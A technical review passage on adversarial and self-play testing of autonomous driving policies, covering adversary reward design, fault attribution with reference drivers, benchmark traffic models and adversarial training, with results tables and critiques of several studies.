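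They tested this with one pedestrian at the crossing from Koren and colleagues' study. They trained one adversary with the original reward and another with the new one, then sampled 1,000 episodes from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common crashes. With the new reward, every crash included some improper driving, which partly follows from the new definition of failure. In most of these crashes, the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the episode.

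In a typical crash from the original search, the pedestrian walks into the side of the passing car. In one from the new search, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. Corso and colleagues say the car is "clearly to blame" for the second crash, but they also attribute it to sensor noise, which the adversary controlled. The car could have stopped if its readings had been accurate, but it is less clear whether any driving policy could have avoided the crash with the readings it received. The fault may therefore lie in the sensors rather than the driving policy.

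A car can also respond properly under RSS and still crash. In another example, the car brakes hard and the pedestrian hits its front corner, but the car's response counts as proper at every step. These judgments also depend on the chosen parameters. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay, but a real car would need a longer one.

One sign in the published reward formula may be wrong and is worth checking before reuse. When an episode ends without a failure, the formula gives a lower reward the more improperly the car drove. The text implies the opposite, since improper driving is supposed to guide the search towards a crash.

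Corso and colleagues also tried a reward for finding crashes that differ from one another, in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. The original search found 25 failures, all with a pedestrian moving too close to a car. The new search found 15 of that kind, four in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. This reward does not account for fault, but the search still found ten failures that may reveal weaknesses in the cars. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards for later work.

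### Restricting the attackers

*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) limits the attackers' behaviour. In its method, STARS, up to three attackers learn together. They receive 10 points when the tested car collides with any vehicle. An attacker loses 10.5 points whenever it changes lane or exceeds a set limit on acceleration. A small extra reward for closeness speeds up learning.

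The penalty for even a single lane change (10.5) exceeds the reward for a crash (10), so the attackers have to succeed by driving steadily in an awkward place at an awkward time. The table gives their success rates against four driving policies. Value iteration and its robust variant plan with a simplified model of the road, while PPO and D3QN, a form of deep Q-learning, are learned policies.

| Road and number of attackers | Value iteration | Robust value iteration | PPO | D3QN |
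|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, one | 47.9% | 47.1% | 1.9% | 13.6% |
| Highway, three | 72.8% | 85.5% | 3.7% | 58.2% |
| Merge, one | 20.2% | 32.3% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Merge, three | 88.0% | 90.3% | 4.2% | 31.0% |
| Roundabout, one | 12.6% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Roundabout, three | 25.6% | 27.0% | 11.3% | 20.8% |

In one crash, two attackers drive ahead of and beside the D3QN car, which tries to overtake between them. In another, the attackers occupy the next lane, and the D3QN car fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front. Slowing down would probably have prevented both crashes.

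Liu and colleagues treat the success rates as rates of crashes the tested car is responsible for. They base this on common-sense judgement and the limits in the reward, and do not test whether another driver would have escaped. Three attackers can still block every way out while driving steadily. Some of the rise in the D3QN car's rate from 13.6% to 58.2% may therefore come from positions no driver could have escaped, although Liu and colleagues attribute the success of larger groups to cooperation between the attackers. They also do not report a run without the penalty, which would show how many trivial crashes the penalty removes.

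### Rules for a valid crash

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, judge the adversary by written rules. They express the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen in a recording. A crash is invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary did one of the following:

- cut in front of the tested car with less than a safe distance between them
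- braked in front of the car when the gap was already unsafe
- accelerated behind the car in the same lane

All other crashes count as valid failures of the tested car. The adversary earns 30 points for a valid crash and gets a small penalty for an invalid one. It also gets a reward at each step when it is closer than the safe distance.

The safe distance assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and equal braking of 5 m/s² for both cars, and adds a margin of 5 metres. When both cars travel at 25 m/s, as they do at the start of the training episodes, the safe distance is 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 10 metres. If the adversary brakes fully from that distance, a tested car that reacts in 0.2 seconds closes the gap by 5 metres and stops safely. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds would need 12.5 metres, so it crashes. Whether braking could have avoided a valid crash therefore depends on the tested car's reaction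 time.

The rules can also classify a crash as invalid when the adversary's driving did not cause it. If the adversary cuts in too closely, and the tested car recovers but later crashes through an unrelated mistake, the crash is still invalid. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand. The tests involve only two vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator.

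Dynasto trains the adversary for 3,000 of its 4,000 test runs. It uses the rest to replay the adversary's successful moves from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, while the tested car reacts to each new situation. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, chooses the starting conditions. This method found 60% to 70% more valid failures across two tested cars than only training the adversary with the same validity reward.

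An earlier method rewarded every crash equally. Although its adversary could react to the tested car, it found fewer valid failures than a search over fixed sequences of moves. Rewarding valid failures directly therefore helps testers find them.

For each car, Humeniuk and colleagues grouped about 200 distinct failures into about 12 patterns. The cars changed lanes into a vehicle beside them, failed to brake when the vehicle ahead slowed down, and cut in so closely that the vehicle behind hit them. A developer can work through a dozen patterns much more easily than 200 recordings.

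### Turning the aggression up and down

A tester can also vary how aggressive the adversary is and record when the tested car starts to fail. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, do this with a setting α between 0 and π/2. The adversary's reward is

r = sin(α) · r_adv + cos(α) · r_eff + penalties for leaving the road + a collision term.

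The term r_adv rewards the adversary for slowing or blocking the tested car, and r_eff rewards it for its own progress. As α rises, weight shifts smoothly from r_eff to r_adv, but the collision term jumps from −1 at the two lowest of the five levels tested to +1 at the other three.

The tests used three cars at a junction without traffic lights. One followed rules, one was trained with PPO, and one was trained with a version of PPO with memory of earlier observations.

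| Collision rate | Rule-based | PPO | PPO with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (mildest) | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Level 2 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Level 3 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| Level 4 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Level 5 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

At the top two levels, all the cars crash almost every time, so those levels can't show which car is better. The crashes of the car with memory at levels 1 and 2 are more informative, because there the adversary loses reward for colliding and mostly tries to complete its own trip. The results do not support Guo and colleagues' description of this car as the most robust of the three and the rule-based car as the weakest. At level 3, the rule-based car had the fewest collisions and reached its destination in 72% of runs, compared with 66% for the car with memory and 28% for the PPO car.

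Guo and colleagues also report a "decision failure rate" based on the RSS right-of-way rule, under which the tested car should yield if the adversary enters the junction first. At the junction, this rate equals the collision rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of car and level, so nearly every crash counts as a decision failure by the tested car. That may be fair at low speeds. A car at 5 m/s with the brakes and reaction time of the first example stops in about 4 metres, and at level 4 the adversary lingers in the car's lane.

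When Guo and colleagues raised the intensity from level 4 to level 5 on a highway, the rule-based car's collision rate rose from 12% to 80%, but its decision failures fell from 40% to 34%. Most of the added collisions therefore do not count as bad decisions by the car. One of the level 5 figures may be wrong, because the car also reached its destination in 34% of those runs, which adds up to more than 100% with the collision rate. Testing a careful reference driver at each level would show at which level the adversary makes collisions unavoidable.

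### Whose idea of proper driving?

All these methods depend on a view of how people ought to drive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Real drivers often cross that line. The lane-change penalty in STARS discourages even careful lane changes, and Dynasto discards every crash that follows a close cut-in. A tester who filters out such behaviour may never learn how the car copes with it.

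The filters can also discard avoidable crashes. Suppose the adversary in Dynasto cuts in 8 metres ahead at 25 m/s and brakes. The gap is below the required 10 metres, so the filter discards any crash that follows as invalid. But a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds would lose only 5 metres of the gap and stop with 3 metres to spare.

Liu and colleagues defend filtering by arguing that a policy developed from wrongly attributed crashes becomes too cautious. For example, a car that learns from being rammed may keep far away from everyone. This is a good reason to leave unavoidable crashes out of training, but a tester can still let the adversary drive rudely and check afterwards whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash.

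In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) check whether the tested car could have avoided a crash. They keep the adversary's path fixed, replace the tested car with a reference driver and run the encounter again. If the reference driver avoids the crash, they attribute the original crash to the tested car. Their main reference driver follows UN Regulation 157, which requires an automated lane-keeping system to match a "careful and competent" human driver.

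On recorded city traffic, this driver avoided 88.7% of the crashes that their adversary caused. A Japanese model of a careful driver avoided 79.7%, and one based on RSS avoided 97.1%. All three avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none of them avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which reference driver the tester chooses. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreements instead of giving only a single rate.

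The check was also applied to crashes from earlier methods. One of these, *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), screens the starting situations. For instance, it requires that the tested car move faster than 1 m/s at some point, so that it is not a "sitting duck". But the main reference driver avoided only 7.3% of that method's crashes, so passing the screening is weak evidence that a crash was avoidable.

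By contrast, *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of its generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact. The 7.3% and 90% figures differ partly because the crashes were generated in different ways, and also because an ideal system is a more demanding standard than a careful human.

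The reference check is limited because, as in log replay, the adversary cannot react to the reference driver. It shows only that the car could have escaped that particular path. Filtering out unavoidable crashes by any method is also wrong for estimating how many people will get hurt, because passengers are injured in those crashes too. A tester can keep every crash in that estimate and use the avoidable ones to find faults and compare drivers.

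### The best manoeuvre available

A crash was avoidable if a reference driver escapes it, but even if the reference driver fails, a better driver might have escaped. The reference drivers in Xiao and colleagues' study can only brake, which cannot save a car from an oncoming vehicle that does not stop. They avoided fewer crashes at roundabouts, where the main one escaped 57.5% of them.

Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that mainly steer. A simulated car learned to race around a track among 15 others, using 170 distance measurements across a 90-degree view. The car was rewarded for speed and had no explicit penalty for a collision, but a crash ended the episode, so it received no further reward. One policy learned by overtaking cars going the same way, while the other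 drove against the traffic and learned to dodge oncoming cars.

They then ran the policies on one-tenth-scale model cars and drove another car at them at a small junction. They compared the policies with a model-predictive planner that treats obstacles as if they repelled the car. Each figure is the share of ten trials, at 1 m/s, in which the car avoided a collision.

| Direction of the other car | Planner | Trained by overtaking | Trained against traffic |
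|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Head-on | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| From the left | 60% | 70% | 70% |

A tester who used the planner as the reference driver would have judged most of the head-on crashes unavoidable, yet the policy trained against traffic avoided a crash in six of ten trials. With so few trials, however, two equally good policies would still produce a split at least as uneven as 6 escapes to 1 about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time. For cars coming from the side, the gaps are only one trial each.

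Sivashangaran and colleagues blame the planner's head-on failures on its slow calculations, which take 13.2 milliseconds compared with 0.2 for the learned policies. But at 1 m/s, the car moves only 1.3 centimetres in that time. The planner used a simplified model of the car's motion to run fast enough, and that simplification may matter more. If so, even more of these crashes would be avoidable with a better planner.

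Steering can also make the crash with the obstacle at 30 metres avoidable. After the half-second reaction time, the car has 20 metres left, which it covers in one second if it does not brake. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it moves over by ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 metres. That is enough to clear a stopped car of ordinary width if the next lane is empty.

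## What other traffic do current benchmarks use, and how do self-play drivers score?

Few published driving scores come from tests with an adversary. Most come from shared benchmarks in which the other vehicles replay recorded driving, follow a simple rule or use a learned policy, and are not trained to make the tested car fail. Several recent drivers that score high on these benchmarks were trained by self-play, in traffic made up largely of copies of themselves. How well their scores measure collision avoidance depends on how the other vehicles in the benchmark behave.

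### Who else is on the road

Log replay is still in use. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports tests of a camera-based driver in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders real scenes from whatever position the car reaches. In these tests, the other road users repeat their logged movements. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, so a replayed vehicle that hits the car from behind should not count against it.

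Other benchmarks build each test around a difficult situation. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, each with one such situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls it the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, in which a network plans directly from camera images. Every car drives the same routes, so scores are easy to compare, but the tests can't be tailored to a particular car's weaknesses.

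*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks with reactive traffic use the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule. A planner called PDM tries 15 versions of this rule with different target speeds, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the best. PDM cannot change lanes, yet it scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, a widely used set of nuPlan scenarios, so a car can evidently do well there without negotiating with other road users.

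| Other traffic | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The car copes with paths that people really drove | Whether it can negotiate with drivers who respond |
| Rule-based followers | The car copes with predictable drivers | Whether it copes with drivers who break the pattern |
| Copies of the tested policy | The car coordinates with drivers who share its habits | Whether it copes with different habits |
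| Independently trained policies | The car does not depend on the habits of one training run | Whether it copes with people, or with hostile drivers |
| A trained adversary | The car survived that particular search | Whether a better search would succeed |

A benchmark can have "adversarial" in its name without including a hostile driver. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested six trained agents under four attack settings and eight defence settings, including no attack and no defence, for a total of 192 configurations. Three of the agents drive on a simulated highway and the other three land a spacecraft. Every attack slightly alters the numbers that the agent observes, so these are false readings in the terms used earlier. None alters the agent's actions or moves another vehicle, and the researchers leave environments with several agents to future work.

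The attacks had little effect on the highway, where all three drivers kept at least 96.9% of their normal return without a defence. Some defences reduced returns much more. One driver, trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm, kept its full return under every attack, but only 15% to 17% of it when a detector replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones. Averaging the last three observations cut its return by almost half. According to the abstract, this averaging "consistently achieves strong performance", which is fair for the lander but not for this driver.

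The highway driver trained with PPO kept 100.0% of its return in every listed combination of attack and defence. The driver may be robust, but a policy that took the same action whatever it observed would get the same result.

### Learning among copies

Self-play produces reactive traffic without anyone designing the other drivers. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used it to train a driver for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Training repeats these steps:

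1. The simulator picks a 200-by-200-metre piece of the city and places 32 vehicles on it at random, from bicycles to buses. Each gets a route of up to eight waypoints.
2. Each vehicle draws its own reward weights, which determine how much it minds crashing, leaving the road or braking hard.
3. Every tenth of a second, the same network receives each vehicle's observation and weights separately, and chooses steering and acceleration for that vehicle.
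4. The simulator moves all the vehicles and gives each its own reward.
5. PPO adjusts the network using the experience of all the vehicles, and the updated network drives them in the next round.

The weights in step 2 give one network many driving styles. A vehicle that hits another at v metres per second loses C(1 + 0.1v) points, where C is drawn between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a vehicle with C = 1 loses 2 points, while one with C = 0.1 loses 0.2, less than the 0.25 it earns for reaching a waypoint. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with C below 0.1. If the weights are independent, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pairs include such a vehicle, so these pairs crashed about four times as often as the rest.

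The traffic also changes during training. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the other cars improve whenever the policy does. A car first learns to avoid drivers who can hardly steer, and later has to merge among skilled ones. Reckless drivers in this traffic may cause crashes, but no car is rewarded for making another fail, so training does not push them to find the manoeuvre that a particular car handles worst.

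### What self-play guarantees

Let J(π, σ) be the return of a driver with policy π when the other driver follows policy σ. If self-play settles down completely, it ends with a policy that is a best response to itself:

J(π, π) ≥ J(π′, π) for every other policy π′.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, J(π, α) = −J(α, π) for any opponent α, so π averages zero against itself. By the inequality above, α averages at most zero against π, so π averages at least zero against every opponent.

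The argument does not hold on the road, where a crash harms both drivers. An adversary can give up its own reward to make the tested car lose more, and the inequality does not cover that case. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes are in variants of zero-sum games.

Drivers who mean no harm can also crash if they learned different conventions. Suppose two cars reach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road. A car gets 2 points for going first, 1 for waiting while the other goes, and 0 if both wait, and each loses 10 if they crash. If everyone lets the main road go first, no driver gains by breaking the rule. The same is true if everyone lets the side road go first, so self-play could settle on either convention. If a main-road driver who learned the first convention meets a side-road driver who learned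 the second, both go and they crash.

The Tartu driver shows that this can happen in practice. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a yield line would collide if both kept their speed. The policy drove both cars, and they never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, contrary to the traffic rule. Hiding the yield lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the policy had learned to decide who goes first from something other than the road markings. A human driver on the main road, expecting the other car to wait, might not brake for it.

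This failure may have occurred because the reward did not penalise crossing a yield line. It may still be hard to fix. Sisask and colleagues note that they have no general way to compute whether a car has yielded, and suggest combining self-play with human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving as a reference during self-play, because policies that only maximise reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people.

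### The same driver in different traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues built the benchmark BehaviorBench to measure how much a driver's score depends on the other traffic. They took starting positions from recordings of real roads and selected 1,000 scenarios with a lot of interaction between vehicles. A run scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane.

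Each driver then drove in several kinds of traffic. SMART is a network that imitates recorded human driving. The "aggressive" and "cautious" cars share one self-play network with different reward weights. The hybrid driver follows PDM unless all 15 of its options score zero, when it uses the self-play policy to suggest actions.

| Tested driver | Rule-based traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Log replay | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
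|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 15.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| PDM | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| Self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| Hybrid | 48.5 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

The self-play driver beats the three non-hybrid drivers in every kind of traffic, though PDM beats it on 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios. Distelzweig and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-play drivers overfit to the traffic they trained in. The scores alone only weakly support this. The self-play driver scores 27% higher among self-play cars than among rule-based ones, but the other four drivers also score 20% to 36% higher there, so self-play traffic seems to be easier for all five.

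The collision rates are better evidence. A self-play driver trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among other self-play cars at any stage of its training. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among rule-based cars, which follow a simple and predictable rule but were not part of its training. That rate did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of self-play. The gap between the two rates was even wider with a more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

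All five drivers scored higher among aggressive cars than among cautious ones, so a tester can't make traffic more difficult just by making the other drivers bolder. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute PDM's low scores to cautious cars that give way and then block it. A car that never reaches its goal scores zero. The cautious policy itself collided slightly more often than the normal one when placed among rule-based cars, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic causes dangerous encounters.

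### Three million kilometres

The best-known self-play driver is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025). It trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, according to Distelzweig and colleagues. Sisask and colleagues report that, in a long test among copies of itself, it drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, which included collisions and leaving the road. They give this result as a reason for attempting a similar system in Tartu.

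For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives human drivers' crash rates as one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. But human drivers encounter strangers, bad weather and things they fail to see, whereas the other cars in Gigaflow's test used the same policy it did. The 3 million kilometres of test driving show that copies of this policy can drive together almost without incident.

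Other benchmarks test Gigaflow among different drivers. Sisask and colleagues list results for Gigaflow and the better of their Tartu drivers on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for breaking rules.

| CARLA routes | Driving score, Gigaflow | Driving score, Tartu driver | Vehicle collisions, Gigaflow | Vehicle collisions, Tartu driver |
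|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 93 | 29 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| LAV | 99 | 17 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

CARLA benchmarks usually count infractions per kilometre. If these figures do too, Gigaflow collided with another vehicle about every 14 kilometres on the Leaderboard routes, a far higher rate than among its copies. Many of these collisions may not have been its fault. Sisask and colleagues examined the 15 vehicle collisions their own driver had on the three sets of routes. In three, another car hit it from behind; in one, a car drove into oncoming traffic; and in one, the vehicles were already touching when the route began. Still, a driver's collision rate among its copies evidently doesn't predict its rate in other traffic.

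Vehicle collisions explain little of the large gap in driving score between the two systems. The Tartu driver often took the wrong road at a junction, ran stop signs and incurred penalties at traffic lights. In training, a line on the road marked each red light, and the reward penalised only crossing that line, so the driver sometimes went around it by moving into the oncoming lane. Its network was also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and it had not trained on CARLA maps.

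Gigaflow had trained on maps from CARLA, so these routes tested it in unfamiliar traffic but on partly familiar kinds of road. A test in another simulator, Waymax, used real roads from Waymo's recordings, and the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenarios and the Tartu driver in 2.20%. Replaying the human driver's recorded path led to collisions in 0.61%, but a recorded path cannot react when other cars depart from the recording, so Gigaflow's lower rate does not show that it drives better than a person.

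Distelzweig and colleagues think that Gigaflow's varied reward weights help it cope with traffic it did not train in. That is plausible, given its Waymax result, but they did not run Gigaflow in BehaviorBench. The Tartu driver also trained with varied weights and still had trouble with CARLA's cars. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one, both would brake in time and then stay stopped. Sisask and colleagues say that one of its failures was relying too heavily on others to cooperate.

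### Mixing the traffic

Later systems add road users that do not share the driver's policy. TerraZero, which Wu and colleagues developed at Applied Intuition, populates real maps with parked cars, rule-based traffic, crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. It varies this mix and the traffic lights between episodes. Wu and colleagues argue that Gigaflow's training lacked such scenes because it contained only stationary obstacles and road users driven by the policy. Gigaflow also simulated the movement of pedestrians, cyclists and trucks with a single car model. TerraZero and *SHRED* (2026) use a separate model for each type, and *SHRED* also gives each type its own rewards and goals.

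Wu and colleagues say that TerraZero's driver is, to their knowledge, the first fully learned policy to rank first on both Val14 and InterPlan, a set of hand-made unusual scenarios. It learned without recordings of human driving and did considerably better than the self-play driver of Distelzweig and colleagues, which scored 67 on Val14, 25 points below PDM. But both benchmarks run the surrounding cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, and TerraZero's training traffic also includes rule-based cars, so its results don't show how it would do among cars that drive very differently.

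*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, compares self-play with a simpler setup. By default, its action model drives the only car that learns in the training traffic. Most other vehicles follow an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model, a few may brake suddenly in front of the car, and pedestrians replay recorded movements. In the self-play version, the model also drives some of the other cars. Without self-play, the model averaged 93.0 on three sets of nuPlan scenarios, and adding a short search over possible actions during the test raised this to 93.6.

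The team found that self-play made only a small difference on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark, because traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model does not reward natural interaction, and they still use the self-play version for real-world deployment. Their explanation fits PDM's strong performance on Val14, but it is also convenient for a team that prefers self-play. A direct check would be to test both versions in traffic that neither trained in, such as SMART's. If the self-play version did clearly better there, the benchmark would explain the small difference on nuPlan.

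Most of these drivers receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Sisask and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of their driver, since real traffic includes hidden objects and detection errors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to camera images, but finds that reinforcement learning directly from images takes too much experience to be practical with large networks. According to *DriveZero*, that system instead trains a teacher on exact positions, then trains a camera-based student to copy it. *DriveZero*'s own camera-based driver also learns from a teacher.

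### Meeting strangers from another training run

A driver that does well only alongside copies of itself may have learned a convention that other drivers don't share, like the side-road rule in the junction example. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested for this in two ways in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. Their method, NOMAD, adapts a driver from one city to another using only the new city's map and basic facts such as speed limits.

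They first trained a policy, π⁰, to imitate human drivers in Boston. In Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, it reached its goal in only 42% of the nine-second test scenarios. They then continued training by self-play on the Singapore map. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training objective also included a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

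objective = (PPO objective) − λ · (average of D_KL(π⁰ ‖ π)).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the imitation policy's. With the two policies in this order, it becomes large when the new policy almost stops doing something that the imitation policy often did. The weight λ was 0.08. After this training, cars reached their goals in 87% to 94% of scenarios, depending on the saved version of the policy.

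In those tests, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles. In their first check for private conventions, Wang and colleagues had the policy drive one car while the others replayed recordings. The car reached its goal less often than it had among copies, but still far more often than the original Boston policy did. Its driving also became more realistic, measured by how closely its speeds, distances and positions matched those of recorded drivers.

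Wang and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the loss of shared conventions. A car driving among copies of itself can merge on the assumption that the others will make room. But recorded cars do not make room for anyone, so even a driver with ordinary human habits could do worse among them. The test therefore cannot distinguish a convention shared only among copies from a reasonable expectation that other people will brake.

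Cross-play avoids this problem because the other cars react. Wang and colleagues trained five policies with different random seeds and tested all 25 pairings. Five pairings paired a policy with itself, and the other 20 combined policies from different training runs. The table shows the success rates, with standard deviations, for the saved version that did best in self-play in each pair of cities.

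| Trained in → adapted to | With itself | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston → Singapore | 94.3% ± 1.1 | 94.3% ± 0.8 |
| Singapore → Boston | 88.5% ± 3.9 | 88.2% ± 2.3 |
| Singapore → Pittsburgh | 86.2% ± 3.0 | 85.8% ± 1.8 |

Across all 48 saved versions tested, the two averages never differed by more than half a percentage point. This is good evidence that NOMAD's success does not depend on habits specific to one run. If the five runs had settled on incompatible rules about who goes first, and these rules often mattered, the cross-play figures would be lower.

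The cross-play result is weaker evidence that the cars would coordinate with truly unfamiliar drivers. All five policies started from the same imitation policy, and the penalty kept them close to it. Wang and colleagues credit this shared starting point for the result. Cross-play would not reveal any habit that all five inherited from the imitation policy or that their shared reward encouraged.

They also trained policies by self-play from scratch, without the imitation policy or the penalty. These policies reached their goals about 99% of the time but drove less like people. Cross-play between them would have tested the explanation directly, because only the map and the reward would have kept their conventions alike. But the published cross-play results cover only the policies that started from human driving.

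The success rate is also a crude measure of how well cars interact. Most of NOMAD's improvement in Singapore came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of episodes to 0.9%, while failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. If driving among cars with unfamiliar policies raised the collision figure by a third, the success rate would drop by only about 0.2 percentage points, which is within the differences Wang and colleagues found. Comparing collision rates in self-play and cross-play would be a more sensitive test.

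### An adversary of their own

None of the tests described here froze a self-play driver and then trained another road user to make it crash. BehaviorBench's aggressive cars come closest, but they were rewarded for their own driving and finished learning before they met the tested car. The attacks in RoAd-RL target a particular frozen policy, but they change only what it observes, and the policies did not learn by self-play. High scores for Gigaflow, TerraZero, DriveZero and NOMAD therefore do not show how easily an adversary could make these drivers crash, or whether the drivers could have avoided those crashes.

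The computing needed to train an adversary is unlikely to be an obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained each NOMAD policy on a billion steps of experience in 72 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor, and an adversary could train in the same simulator with a similar amount of computing. It might first exploit a habit seen in the Tartu driver's results. That driver often pulls out of a side road and leaves the car on the main road to give way, so an adversary on the main road could learn to slow down as if to let it out, then accelerate.

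## Does training against adversaries make a driver more robust?

In adversarial training, a driver practises against an adversary that tries to make it crash. MAD-ARL retrained two pairs of drivers this way and got conflicting results, but did not compare them with drivers trained for the same length of time without an adversary. Three larger studies from 2025 and 2026 compare adversarially trained drivers with drivers trained only in recorded traffic.

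### The best worst case

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the traffic it is given. Adversarial training looks for

max over π of min over α of J(π, α),

where J(π, α) is the return of a driver with policy π when it meets adversary α. The inner minimum finds the adversary that hurts a given driver most, and the outer maximum finds the driver that this treatment hurts least. Suppose driver A earns 60 points in ordinary traffic and 10 against its worst adversary, while driver B earns 50 and 30. Ordinary training prefers A. The max-min objective prefers B and accepts the loss of 10 points on a normal day. Littman's minimax-Q applied the same standard to soccer.

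Pinto and colleagues (2017) turned the objective into a training procedure for neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The agent and the adversary take turns learning, starting with the agent, and each stays fixed while the other learns. Because each side trains only against the current version of the other, the process may cycle instead of settling on the agent with the best worst-case performance.

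### How the training can backfire

An adversary can be too strong for a driver to learn from. Sharif and Marijan gave this explanation for the MAD-ARL drivers whose collision rates rose after retraining. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that most existing methods run this risk, because they reward the adversary for collisions without requiring that the driver could have avoided them.

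A driver can also overfit to one kind of attack. If the adversary always cuts in from the left, for example, the driver may learn to keep to the right edge of its lane, which doesn't help when a car ahead brakes hard.

The third danger is that a driver that expects an attack in every episode may become too cautious and learn to drive very slowly. The max-min objective does not discourage this, because it counts only the worst case. In practice, researchers mix attacked and ordinary episodes. A tester can detect excessive caution by measuring how much of its route the car completes in ordinary traffic, which all three studies report.

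### Attacks that follow the driver

The usual point of comparison is CAT, a method that Zhang, Peng and colleagues published in 2023. CAT starts from a recorded traffic scene. A forecasting network proposes several paths that a nearby vehicle might take next, and CAT picks the one with the highest product of three probabilities:

P(path | scene) · P(driver's path | adversary's path, policy) · P(collision | both paths).

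The first factor favours natural behaviour and the last favours a crash. CAT estimates the driver's path from its recent drives, so the attacks change as the driver learns. CAT stands for "closed-loop adversarial training", and the loop runs from one episode to the next. Within an episode, the hostile vehicle follows its chosen path regardless of what the driver does, much as in log replay. The three newer studies also choose the adversary's path in advance. Kuutti and colleagues' adversary, by contrast, could wait until the following car accelerated and then brake.

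*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) objects that methods like CAT aim only at collisions, although the driver's reward also covers progress, comfort and staying on the road. It also objects that their forecaster never changes. As the driver improves, its remaining weaknesses involve behaviour that the forecaster seldom proposes, so the attacks gradually become less useful.

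### Targeting the whole return

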